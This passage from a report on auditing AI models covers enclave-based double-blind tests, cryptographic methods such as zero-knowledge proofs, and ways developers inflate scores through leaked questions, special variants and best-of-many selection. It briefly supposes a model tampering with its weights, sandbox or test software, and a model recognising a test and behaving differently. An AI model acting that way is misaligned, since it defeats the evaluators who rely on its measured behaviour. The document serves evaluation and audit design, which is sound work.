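Trask and colleagues admit that three gaps remained: AVERI could not check some proprietary functions in Google's code, outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's own services confirmed the attestation.

Each gap would matter less if the other two were closed. If a proprietary function contained a hidden instruction to save the test questions, an operating system that blocks outgoing messages should still stop the questions from leaving the enclave. But the auditor would need to know that the enclave was running that operating system and not an altered one, which reproducible builds and attestation are meant to show. In the pilots, Google wrote the proprietary functions, built the operating system and checked the attestation report, so a dishonest Google could in principle have got around all three safeguards.

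Nothing suggests that Google did so, and it would have had to deliberately deceive its partners. The operating system's public source code and published measurements would also have made this harder, and outsiders have validated the process that produces the builds. Google told AVERI about the proprietary functions in advance, and AVERI accepted the set-up. This seems reasonable for a first trial on an older, cheaper model. It would be harder to defend if the score decided whether Google could release a new model.

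The attestation gap is the easiest to close. Intel's independent verification service for Confidential Space was generally available by early July, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026), and AVERI's pilot ran in July and August. Google Cloud acknowledges that customers in highly regulated industries, such as healthcare, may need a third party to handle attestation. The proprietary functions are a bigger problem, because Google would have to rewrite part of Gemini's inference code with open-source components.

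Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could one day be used to test models for dangerous hacking skills. They write that if a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or the test software, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. That would require software that keeps measuring the enclave during the test, since a measurement taken only at start-up would miss any later change. The pilots did not include this.

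### MedPerf moves into an enclave

The enclave version of MedPerf, which Mitchell reported on 7 August, uses the same combination of Intel processors and H100 GPUs as the Gemini pilots. It is meant to hide the model's code from the hospitals and to hide the scans from the model owner and Google.

Researchers in the FeTS brain-tumour project are already using it with private MRI scans from several countries. Participants include Spyridon Bakas of Indiana University, Yury Velichko of Northwestern University and Amber Simpson of the University of Alberta. Mitchell cites a model that was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another, but does not say whether either figure came from an enclave. Velichko's praise for the system concerns federated learning on Google's cloud, so it isn't direct evidence about audits either.

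After the move, the enclave is on Google's machines, so a hospital presumably has to agree to send its scans there in encrypted form instead of keeping them in the building. A hospital with no suitable GPUs might welcome this, but another might decide that its rules forbid sending patient records to a cloud company, even encrypted. The hospital's lawyers would have to judge whether sending out a record that nobody outside can read counts as releasing it.

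An earlier proof of concept by MLCommons did not force that choice. The hospital put its dataset in an enclave that could be in the cloud or on its own premises. Before each test, the enclave and a *smart contract* (a program that enforces agreed rules automatically) checked each other, and the contract limited what anyone could do with the data. An enclave on the premises would keep the scans in the building, but hospital staff would have physical access to the machine holding the model. A model owner worried about hardware attacks might object to this arrangement.

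### Models that need many machines

All the published details of the Gemini pilots concern a model that fits on one GPU, but the largest models do not fit on one. A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so a GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold at most 40 billion weights, with no room left for the calculations. A model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 GB, or at least 25 such GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the protected mode on chips like the H100 did not support several GPUs. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them.

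Each additional machine gives the auditor another attestation to check, and any machine that fails or gives a false attestation could expose the questions. The connections between machines can also leak information, even when nobody can read the messages. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a company has built its model. The parties also have to schedule the work, track its progress and agree on who pays for the machines, none of which caused much trouble with GPT-2.

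A larger cluster makes it more important to hide the model's architecture from the auditor too. Trask and colleagues propose *deferred execution*, in which the auditor writes a list of operations and the enclave later runs them on the real model. The auditor can then request a particular measurement without seeing how the company's code produces it.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have announced another double-blind test of a proprietary model. But companies are building much of the technology such tests need for another purpose, *private inference*, which keeps customers' prompts hidden from the company that runs the model. In June, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had built a platform with Apple for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests in the cloud without being able to read them. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*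 that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference.

If companies offered their largest models this way, an auditor could send secret test questions as an ordinary customer. The weights would stay on the company's machines, and the auditor would check the same attestation as other customers. This might remove much of the legal work and code review that slowed the pilots. But the auditor would have less control over the set-up and would still need evidence that the software inside the enclave does not keep the questions.

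Miller describes an experiment that gives some reason for caution. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. After the experiment revealed a breach or misuse, the AI marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which offers only enclave-based inference. Three providers are a small sample, and the prompts could have leaked somewhere other than inside an enclave. An auditor could use the same method by including a few fake passwords among the test questions.

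In November, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first system for confidential inference on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The system pairs TPUs with AMD processors and could let auditors test Gemini models too large for the single-GPU set-up. But the auditors would then be relying on Google as the model's owner, the cloud operator and the designer of the AI chip, and on AMD for the processor.

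## Can cryptography replace trust in the hardware?

An auditor who uses an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone with access to the machine. Three cryptographic methods rely on mathematics instead. *Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. *Homomorphic encryption* allows computation on data without decrypting it. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. All three work well on small problems, but only zero-knowledge proofs have come close to practical use on large language models, and they don't hide the test questions from the model owner.

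### Adding up scores in secret

Suppose three hospitals have tested a diagnostic model. It got 90 of 100 cases right at hospital A, 170 of 200 at hospital B and 63 of 100 at hospital C. The hospitals will publish how many cases they used and the model's overall score, but not their own results.

Each hospital splits its count into three *shares*. It picks two at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that all three add up to its count modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits of the sum matter. If Hospital A's count is 90, it might pick 412 and 885. Its third share is then 793, because the three add up to 2,090. Hospital A keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two hospitals, which do the same with their own counts.

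| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 412 | 885 | 793 | 90 |
| B's count | 268 | 547 | 355 | 170 |
| C's count | 730 | 604 | 729 | 63 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 410 | 36 | 877 | 323 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. These sums, 410, 36 and 877, add up to 1,323, so the total is 323. The model got 323 of 400 cases right, or 80.75%. Hospital B has seen the number 885 from hospital A, but that number was equally likely whatever A's count was.

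If B and C work together, they can subtract their own counts from the published total of 323 and find A's. No protocol that publishes the total can prevent this.

Hospital C could also cheat by waiting until the others had announced 410 and 36, then announcing whatever number produced the total it wanted. A *commitment* prevents this. Each hospital joins its number to a long random string and publishes a hash of the two, and all three reveal their numbers only once every hash is public. If a hospital then changed its number, the new number would not match its hash. Without the random string, anyone could hash all 1,000 possible numbers and see which one matched. But a commitment only stops C from changing its number later, so nobody will notice if C enters 93 instead of 63 at the start.

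The overall figure of 80.75% that the method produces also hides the model's poor score at one hospital. The model scored 90% and 85% at two hospitals but 63% at the third, a difference that could matter a great deal to a fourth hospital.

The hospitals could agree to reveal slightly more, with each one also sharing its percentage score and the square of that score, using a larger modulus. The totals are then 238 and 19,294, from which the auditor can calculate a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points, a clear warning that the sites differ. With three hospitals this reveals too much, because A can subtract its own figures and work out that the other scores were 85% and 63%, which it could not do with 30 hospitals.

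### Running a whole model on shares

The parties can also run the model itself this way, with the owner splitting its weights into shares and the hospital splitting its scans. Addition is still easy, because each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying two secret numbers $x$ and $y$ takes messages. In the standard method, the parties prepare shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c = ab$ in advance. They then reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, which look random, and each party calculates its share of

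$$xy = c + db + ea + de.$$

A neural network also contains *non-linear* steps, such as comparing a number with zero or taking an exponential. Each one takes the parties several rounds of messages, and a language model has a huge number of them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights. These dimensions imply that reading a text of 4,096 tokens takes about 29 billion evaluations of non-linear functions. If each evaluation required only 100 bytes of messages, the parties would exchange nearly three terabytes for one text.

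### Running a model on encrypted questions

Homomorphic encryption replaces most of those messages with computation. The auditor makes a key, encrypts the test questions and sends them to the model owner. The owner runs the model on the encrypted questions and returns encrypted answers, which only the auditor can decrypt. The weights stay on the owner's computers, and the owner cannot read the questions.

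In one simple type of encryption, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. The owner can therefore calculate a weighted sum, the basic operation in a neural network, without decrypting anything:

$$\prod_i \text{Enc}(x_i)^{w_i} = \text{Enc}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

If the auditor's hidden numbers are 3 and 5 and the owner's weights are 2 and 4, the result decrypts to 26.

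The trouble again comes from the non-linear steps. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, but the owner cannot tell whether an encrypted number is negative. More advanced schemes can both add and multiply encrypted numbers, so the owner can use a polynomial that roughly imitates the step. Between −1 and 1, the quadratic with the smallest average squared error is

$$\max(0, x) \approx \frac{3}{32} + \frac{x}{2} + \frac{15x^2}{32}.$$

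For $x = 0.5$ this gives 0.46 instead of 0.5, which may be tolerable. For $x = 4$, outside the intended range, it gives 9.6 instead of 4. A longer polynomial fits better but needs more multiplications, and each one increases the random noise that these schemes add to keep the data secret. Too much noise makes the result impossible to decrypt, so the owner has to keep reducing it with a slow procedure called *bootstrapping*. A language model needs bootstrapping through dozens of layers, and must then pick each new token from a long list (152,064 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B), which takes many more comparisons.

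Even if encrypted computation became much less demanding, it would keep the auditor's questions private without proving which model answered them. The owner could run a different model on the encrypted questions, and the answers would decrypt just as well. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, argue that a method for running a model privately can also be used to check, with little extra computation, that the provider ran the right one. That would solve the verification problem, but it still requires a practical way to run the model privately.

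### Proving that a model earned its score

A zero-knowledge proof starts from the opposite end, by guaranteeing the computation. The model owner publishes a commitment $C_W$ to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then fixes the test set, with questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The owner runs the model and publishes a score $s$ with a proof that it knows weights $W$ for which

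$$\text{Com}(W) = C_W \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_W(x_i) = y_i] = s.$$

Here $f_W(x_i)$ is the model's answer to question $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

A checker can verify this without repeating the whole calculation. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, and the checker can quickly test a claim that $AB = C$ by picking a random vector $r$ and checking whether $A(Br) = Cr$. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million. If $C$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the prover had to fix $C$ before learning $r$. Modern proof systems use similar random checks on matrices that stay hidden behind commitments. They take the random numbers from a hash of everything the prover has already fixed,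 so the prover can produce the proof without interacting with the checker.

For non-linear steps, the prover typically shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table. Solberg counts 108 billion of these lookups in a proof for a text of 4,096 tokens. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a company trained a model, the step that turns attention scores into proportions took 56–64% of the proving time on models with one to two billion weights.

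In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used short zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with secret weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public test data. They did this so that customers would not have to take a developer's own results at face value. ZkAudit, another 2024 design, applied such proofs to audits more generally.

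### Who has to see the questions

In the 2024 design by South and colleagues, everyone can see the test inputs. ZkAudit does not hide the test from the model owner either. Bucknall and colleagues point out that both designs assume the owner can see the whole audit.

The newer systems have the same limitation. With Sable, both the company that makes the proof and the auditor who checks it need the full text of the question and the answer. With FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the proof hides the weights from the auditor, but the company still handles the question in readable form. Whoever makes the proof has to run the model on the question, so "zero knowledge" describes only what the checker learns.

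An auditor can reduce the damage by making the owner commit to its weights before seeing the questions. The owner then cannot train the committed model on them, so the current score stays valid. But the owner could use the questions to train its next model, so the auditor has to write new ones each time. A double-blind test in an enclave avoids the need for new questions.

### A valid proof of a bad test

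A proof that a score was computed correctly does not show that the test was good. In the contamination example at the start, leaked questions raised a model's score from 60% to 70%. A zero-knowledge proof would certify the 70%, because the model did get that score on the test. It would also certify a high score on a test with questions that any model could answer.

Letting the owner choose the test makes this worse, because the owner could try 20 test sets in private and publish a valid proof for only the one with the best score. The auditor, or someone else independent of the owner, therefore has to choose the test set.

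The proof, like an enclave's log entry, cannot show whether the company sells the committed model to its customers, but the same technology can help check this after the audit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes that a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. An auditor could occasionally buy ordinary responses and check them against the commitment used in the test.

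### What a proof costs in 2026

Zero-knowledge proofs were feasible for large models by November 2026, although Pal and colleagues had written in February that they were still infeasible. The table compares two systems from November with zkLLM, a leading system from 2024.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Weights | 7 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 32.5 billion |
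| Proving time | 388 seconds | 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 18.8 MB per text | 141 MB |
| Checking time | 2.4 seconds | About 17 seconds per text | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The zkLLM figures come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg developed Sable and also reports FlashProve's batch time. The other FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve and Sable each ran on a single GPU.

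Making a FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Solberg puts the figure for Sable at 41 to 50 times. Earlier systems were far slower. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one of them, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens on a machine that could generate them in 95 milliseconds, or about 1,560 times as long. The models and computers differ too much for an exact comparison, but the improvement is large.

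At these speeds, an auditor could run a modest test. One GPU running FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours to prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each. The proofs would take up 19 GB, and checking them one after another would take nearly five hours. Before the first proof, the owner must commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Sable would need about 26 hours for 1,000 texts of 4,096 tokens and would cost about \$64.

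FlashProve is best suited to multiple-choice exams. According to Solberg, a standard FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model gives the highest probability of coming next. That is enough if the answer is a single letter. For longer answers, an optional mode checks every token against a looser standard. This mode doesn't check the random choices a chatbot usually makes between likely words, and it would accept an answer that someone had cut short. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices and where the answer ends.

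However, Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all of them. An audit with a separate proof for each of 20,000 questions would therefore reveal the whole model. Solberg recommends the current version only for open-weight models.

### The model in the proof is not quite the model on sale

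Commercial models use *floating-point* numbers, which computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. GPUs change the order depending on how busy they are, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers on different runs. A proof needs one exact answer, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

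The replacement behaves slightly differently from the original. On a standard collection of text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original on the most likely next token in 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve's version of its model, the figure was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Exam scores may change less, since a different word often leaves the answer the same. For two other models in Solberg's tests, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam. But if the pass mark is 80% and the replacement scores 80.5%, an auditor still couldn't be sure that the original would pass.

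The owner could remove the difference by selling the whole-number version. Solberg's software for this generated text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version when handling 32 requests at once. Companies might accept the slower speed for a few sensitive uses, but probably not for everything they sell.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove what the ordinary model did, floating-point numbers included. The company records the model's calculations as it runs, commits to them, and then proves that a random sample of them was correct to within normal rounding. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is bad and the proof covers $k$ random samples, the chance of catching at least one bad piece is

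$$1 - (1 - \sigma)^k.$$

The method is designed to catch companies that secretly switch to a cheaper model. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money would change more than that. But a company trying to raise its score on a multiple-choice exam could change an answer by replacing a single token. An audit would therefore need much stricter settings, and more samples make the proof require more computation. The largest model for which Song reports a full proving time has only 0.6 billion weights, and the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

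Other papers try to save time by proving only part of the computation or by splitting the proof into pieces. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random selection of a model's layers and was tested on models with up to 70 billion weights, though the largest test was run only once. *Towards Verifiable AI* checks only the values along selected paths through the network, which takes milliseconds but could miss an error elsewhere. *NanoZK* (2026) proves every layer separately, with hashes linking each layer's output to the next layer's input, so that many computers can share the work.

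An auditor could sample whole answers instead. The owner would commit to all 1,000 answers before the auditor chose which ones it had to prove. If the owner had falsified 50 of them to raise its score by five percentage points, requiring complete proofs for a random 60 would catch at least one falsified answer with a probability of about 95%. This would cut the work of producing proofs by a factor of about 17, and each sampled answer would still be fully checked. The auditor should count an answer as wrong if the owner fails to prove it, or the owner could blame technical problems whenever a question went badly.

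Cryptography also needs correct software. FlashProve's developers proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They also wrote two programs to check proofs, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic still doesn't promise that the written description, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. The checking program should reject any false score caused by an error there, but the error could still expose the weights.

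### Fairness audits with protected attributes

Cryptography is already practical for some smaller audits. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's lending model approves applicants from an ethnic minority less often. The bank does not record ethnicity, which is a *protected attribute* under many discrimination laws. A statistics agency does, but it is not allowed to give the records to the bank.

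The agency can encrypt a 1 for each applicant from the minority and a 0 for everyone else, and send the encrypted list to the bank. The bank combines the entries for the people it approved, which adds up the hidden ones and zeros, and sends back the encrypted total. This needs only the simple type of encryption, because the calculation has no non-linear steps. Suppose there were 1,000 applicants, 300 of them from the minority, and the bank approved 600. If the agency decrypts the total and gets 135, the bank approved 45% of minority applicants and 66% of the others. The bank does not learn anyone's ethnicity, and the agency does not learn who got a loan.

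The bank could abuse this by sending back the entry for just one person. If the agency announced the result, the bank would learn that person's ethnicity. The agency should therefore withhold small counts and limit how many totals it will decrypt, since the difference between two large totals can also reveal one person's ethnicity. The bank could still lie about whom it approved.

A zero-knowledge proof can deal with that lie by tying the result to a committed model. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a fairness score from the model's hidden weights and public summary statistics about the data. It doesn't run the model on every applicant, so proving time grows with model size as it does for a single prediction. For neural networks, the calculation uses a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes, so the score seems to be a bound on unfairness rather than a measured gap in approval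 rates. The auditor also learns the model's architecture, though the owner can disguise it by adding dummy neurons and layers.

Cryptography doesn't determine which kind of fairness to measure. A model can approve two groups at the same rate and still reject a larger share of the creditworthy applicants in one of them.

### Cryptography or an enclave?

Cryptography can replace trust in the hardware today for adding up hospital scores or comparing approval rates, but not for a double-blind test of a large language model. Beers and Toner list secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs among the technologies that OpenMined's software uses, but OpenMined chose enclaves for its trials with Anthropic and Google.

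The two approaches could work well together. If the owner made a zero-knowledge proof inside an enclave, the enclave would hide the questions from the owner and the proof would protect the score. Someone who broke the hardware could still steal the questions or the weights, but could not do the more serious harm of faking an answer from the committed model. However, the test would take dozens of times more computation, and the enclave would have to protect the about 290 GB of ordinary memory that FlashProve needs besides the GPU.

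| Method | What it hides | What it proves | Whom the auditor has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's inputs from the others | In its basic form, nothing about whether the inputs are true | The parties not to collude or enter false data | Tiny for adding scores; possibly terabytes of messages per long text for a large language model |
| Homomorphic encryption | The questions from the owner, and the weights from the auditor | Nothing about which model ran | The owner to run the agreed model | Low for simple counts; very high for a large language model |
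| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights from the auditor, but not the questions from the owner | That the committed model gave these answers | The mathematics and the checking software | About 72–94 times normal running for a 400-billion-weight model |
| Secure enclave | The questions from the owner, and the weights from the auditor | Which software ran, if the hardware is sound | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | Estimates range from under 5% extra to a fivefold slowdown; published tests used one GPU |

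## How can a model owner game a test it cannot see?

Hiding the questions stops a model owner from preparing the exact answers, but the owner can still influence the score. It can train on material that resembles the test, submit a version it does not sell, or enter many versions and publish the best result. Some of this happens by accident or with the tester's permission, so an inflated score does not prove cheating.

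### Training on leaked or similar questions

The contamination formula at the start assumed that a model gets every leaked question right. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how many copies of a test must leak for this to happen. They trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to near the maximum.

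The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to almost zero. An auditor can use the same check by writing altered versions of some hidden questions. If a model gets 80% of 500 original questions right and 70% of 500 altered ones, the gap is probably not due to chance, because its margin of error is about 5 points. The auditor must also check that the altered questions are no harder. The experiment trained models only on exact copies of the test, so it does not show whether this check would catch a model trained on reworded questions.

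A leak can be detectable before it raises the score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to each token of the correct solutions. By that measure, a single copy of the test took almost all the models past the estimated limit of what unlimited training on clean text could achieve. An auditor who can see these probabilities might therefore notice a leak that the scores do not reveal, but owners prefer to keep the probabilities secret.

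The largest model in these experiments had 344 million weights, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn against applying the exact numbers to leading models. A large model can solve many of the problems without help, which makes it harder to tell memory from skill. Leaks seem to be common, though. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for about half of the 31 models it covered.

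An owner that has never seen the hidden questions can still train on similar ones. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. The researchers trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and compared each with a model from Meta on 500 other prompts from the site.

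| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on a general-knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training raised the model's score on Arena prompts but did not improve its general knowledge. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, objects that a language model judged these answers, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. That is a fair objection to claims about the leaderboard, but the experiment still shows that practice on questions from the same source can raise a test score without making the model better at other things.

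New questions must also differ from earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. An auditor should compare each new question with any that earlier tests have exposed.

The answer to a secret test question can already be published. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a very hard mathematics problem that no model had solved until OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author did not know about. Cutting off internet access during the test would stop a model from looking up such a paper, but not from remembering it.

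### A private benchmark that a developer could read

That problem came from FrontierMath, which is also a well-documented case of a developer having access to a supposedly private test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. The exception was a *holdout set* of 50 problems, still in preparation, whose solutions OpenAI would not get.

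Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to use the material in training. It also quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful." OpenAI's reply comes from an employee quoted in a forum post by bruce. The employee said that OpenAI did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, downloaded the problems long after it had frozen the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version.

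If this claim is true, it answers the main worries, because OpenAI could neither have trained on the problems nor used them to choose between versions of the model. But outsiders could not check the claim, and the holdout set did not exist when OpenAI announced the score.

Epoch has since used held-out problems to check later models. For Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, OpenAI had 28 problems with solutions and Epoch kept another 20 to itself. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of OpenAI's 28 problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones, and finds no evidence of over-fitting. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of the others. On the easier tiers, it solved 42% of the held-out problems and 52% of the others. Epoch found neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant.

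These checks are reassuring but weak. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 problems and Epoch held back 53. With so few held-out problems, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 15 points either way. The result is therefore consistent with no gain from OpenAI's access, but also with a gain of more than 20 points. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty, which could hide a gain. An auditor planning such a check should hold back more questions and choose them at random.

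In June 2026, Epoch AI announced *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a major revision that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the benchmark. An auditor can use mistakes in an old answer key to look for memorisation, since a model that had memorised the key would tend to repeat them. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI promises everyone access on the same terms to the checking software for a newer collection of unsolved problems.

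### Choosing the tests and the hospitals

An owner can also improve its score by declining tests it expects to do badly on. In the earlier example of five hospitals, the model's pooled score was 89% and its site average was 84%. If the owner had refused to let hospital E take part, the pooled score would have been 92% and the site average 89%. The owner could make that choice without seeing any scans, because it might know that E treats unusual patients or uses a scanner missing from the training data.

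The auditor should therefore choose the tests and sites, and publish the list before anyone runs the model. If the owner refuses a test or site, the report should name it and give the reason. Some refusals are reasonable, for example when a hospital treats children and the owner sells the model only for adults. Readers can judge whether a refusal is reasonable if they know about it.

### A special version for the test

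In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version to the public. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but anyone who looked only at the ranking could easily have assumed that it applied to the public version.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that it will release an identical model. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. This penalty gives companies a reason to be honest, but Arena can apply it only if it detects the difference.

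For stronger evidence, an auditor can require the owner to publish a cryptographic commitment to the model before the test. Anyone with access to the released model's files can later check that they match the commitment.

The commitment has to cover the model's set-up as well as its weights. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a semi-private reasoning test with the organisers' standard *harness*, the software that passes questions to a model and handles its replies. With a different set-up, called a provider adapter, the same model scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026). The organisers reported both results openly, and OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher one. Because the set-up can change the score this much, the parties should agree beforehand on the harness, the standing instructions, the safety filters, the tools and the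 limits on computing time. The auditor should test the set-up that customers will get.

A model may also recognise a test as a test and behave differently, and keeping the questions secret does not prevent this.

### The best of 27 variants

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models. They found that Meta privately tested 27 variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and that Google privately tested 10 between January and March 2025. Companies could see each variant's score without having to publish it.

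An owner can gain from this even if every variant is equally good. Suppose each one would get 80% right on an unlimited supply of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. Some variants will score above 80% by luck and others below. For 27 independent draws from a bell curve, the highest is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about 82.5%, although it is no better than the rest.

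| Variants tested | Expected best score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0 points |
| 3 | 81.1% | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 81.9% | 1.9 points |
| 27 | 82.5% | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 83.2% | 3.2 points |

A couple of points can matter a great deal if there is a pass mark. If it is 82%, one such variant would pass about 6% of the time, but if the owner can enter 27 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%.

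The calculation assumes that the variants' scores are independent and that the variants are equally good, which may make the effect look larger or simpler than it is in practice. Similar variants that answer the same questions will tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the overstatement falls by half, to about 1.3 points. The variants may also differ in quality, in which case the owner is partly choosing a better model. If real differences and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, the winner of 27 will score about 3.6 points above average, and half of that lead will reflect better quality.

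Singh and colleagues measured the effect on the live site by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still moves up the ranking.

The two sides disagree much more about how large the advantage is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the gain in its own simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena says these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena's own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual rating scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes against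 an otherwise equal model, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

A rough calculation supports Arena if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 variants would look about 14 points better than it is. The effect is larger with fewer votes. The two identical entries had margins of error of about 21 points, and with that much noise the best of 27 variants would look roughly 21 points better than it is. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena is defending its leaderboard.

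Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score and limit each company to a few private variants at once, such as three. The table shows that a limit alone would not remove the bias. Publishing the number of attempts also helps, because a reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can allow for luck.

Arena's 2026 policy still lets companies test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. When a company releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes. Fresh data are the best remedy because a variant's luck on the old questions does not carry over to new ones. But the final score should use only the new results, since averaging 1,000 old answers with 1,000 new ones would leave half of the 2.5-point overstatement.

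An auditor with a hidden test has an advantage over Arena here, because the owner cannot score a variant without the auditor's help. The auditor can therefore limit the owner to one attempt per release. The owner can still do a trial run on practice questions to find technical faults.

### Scoring the same owner many times

A model owner may need more than one attempt, for example to show that it has fixed a fault. The owner can then use each score to decide what to change next. The organisers of the COVID-19 contest described earlier suspected that a team had adapted to the hidden patients this way. This is riskier than testing 27 unrelated variants, because an owner that learns from each result can fit the test more closely than it could by luck.

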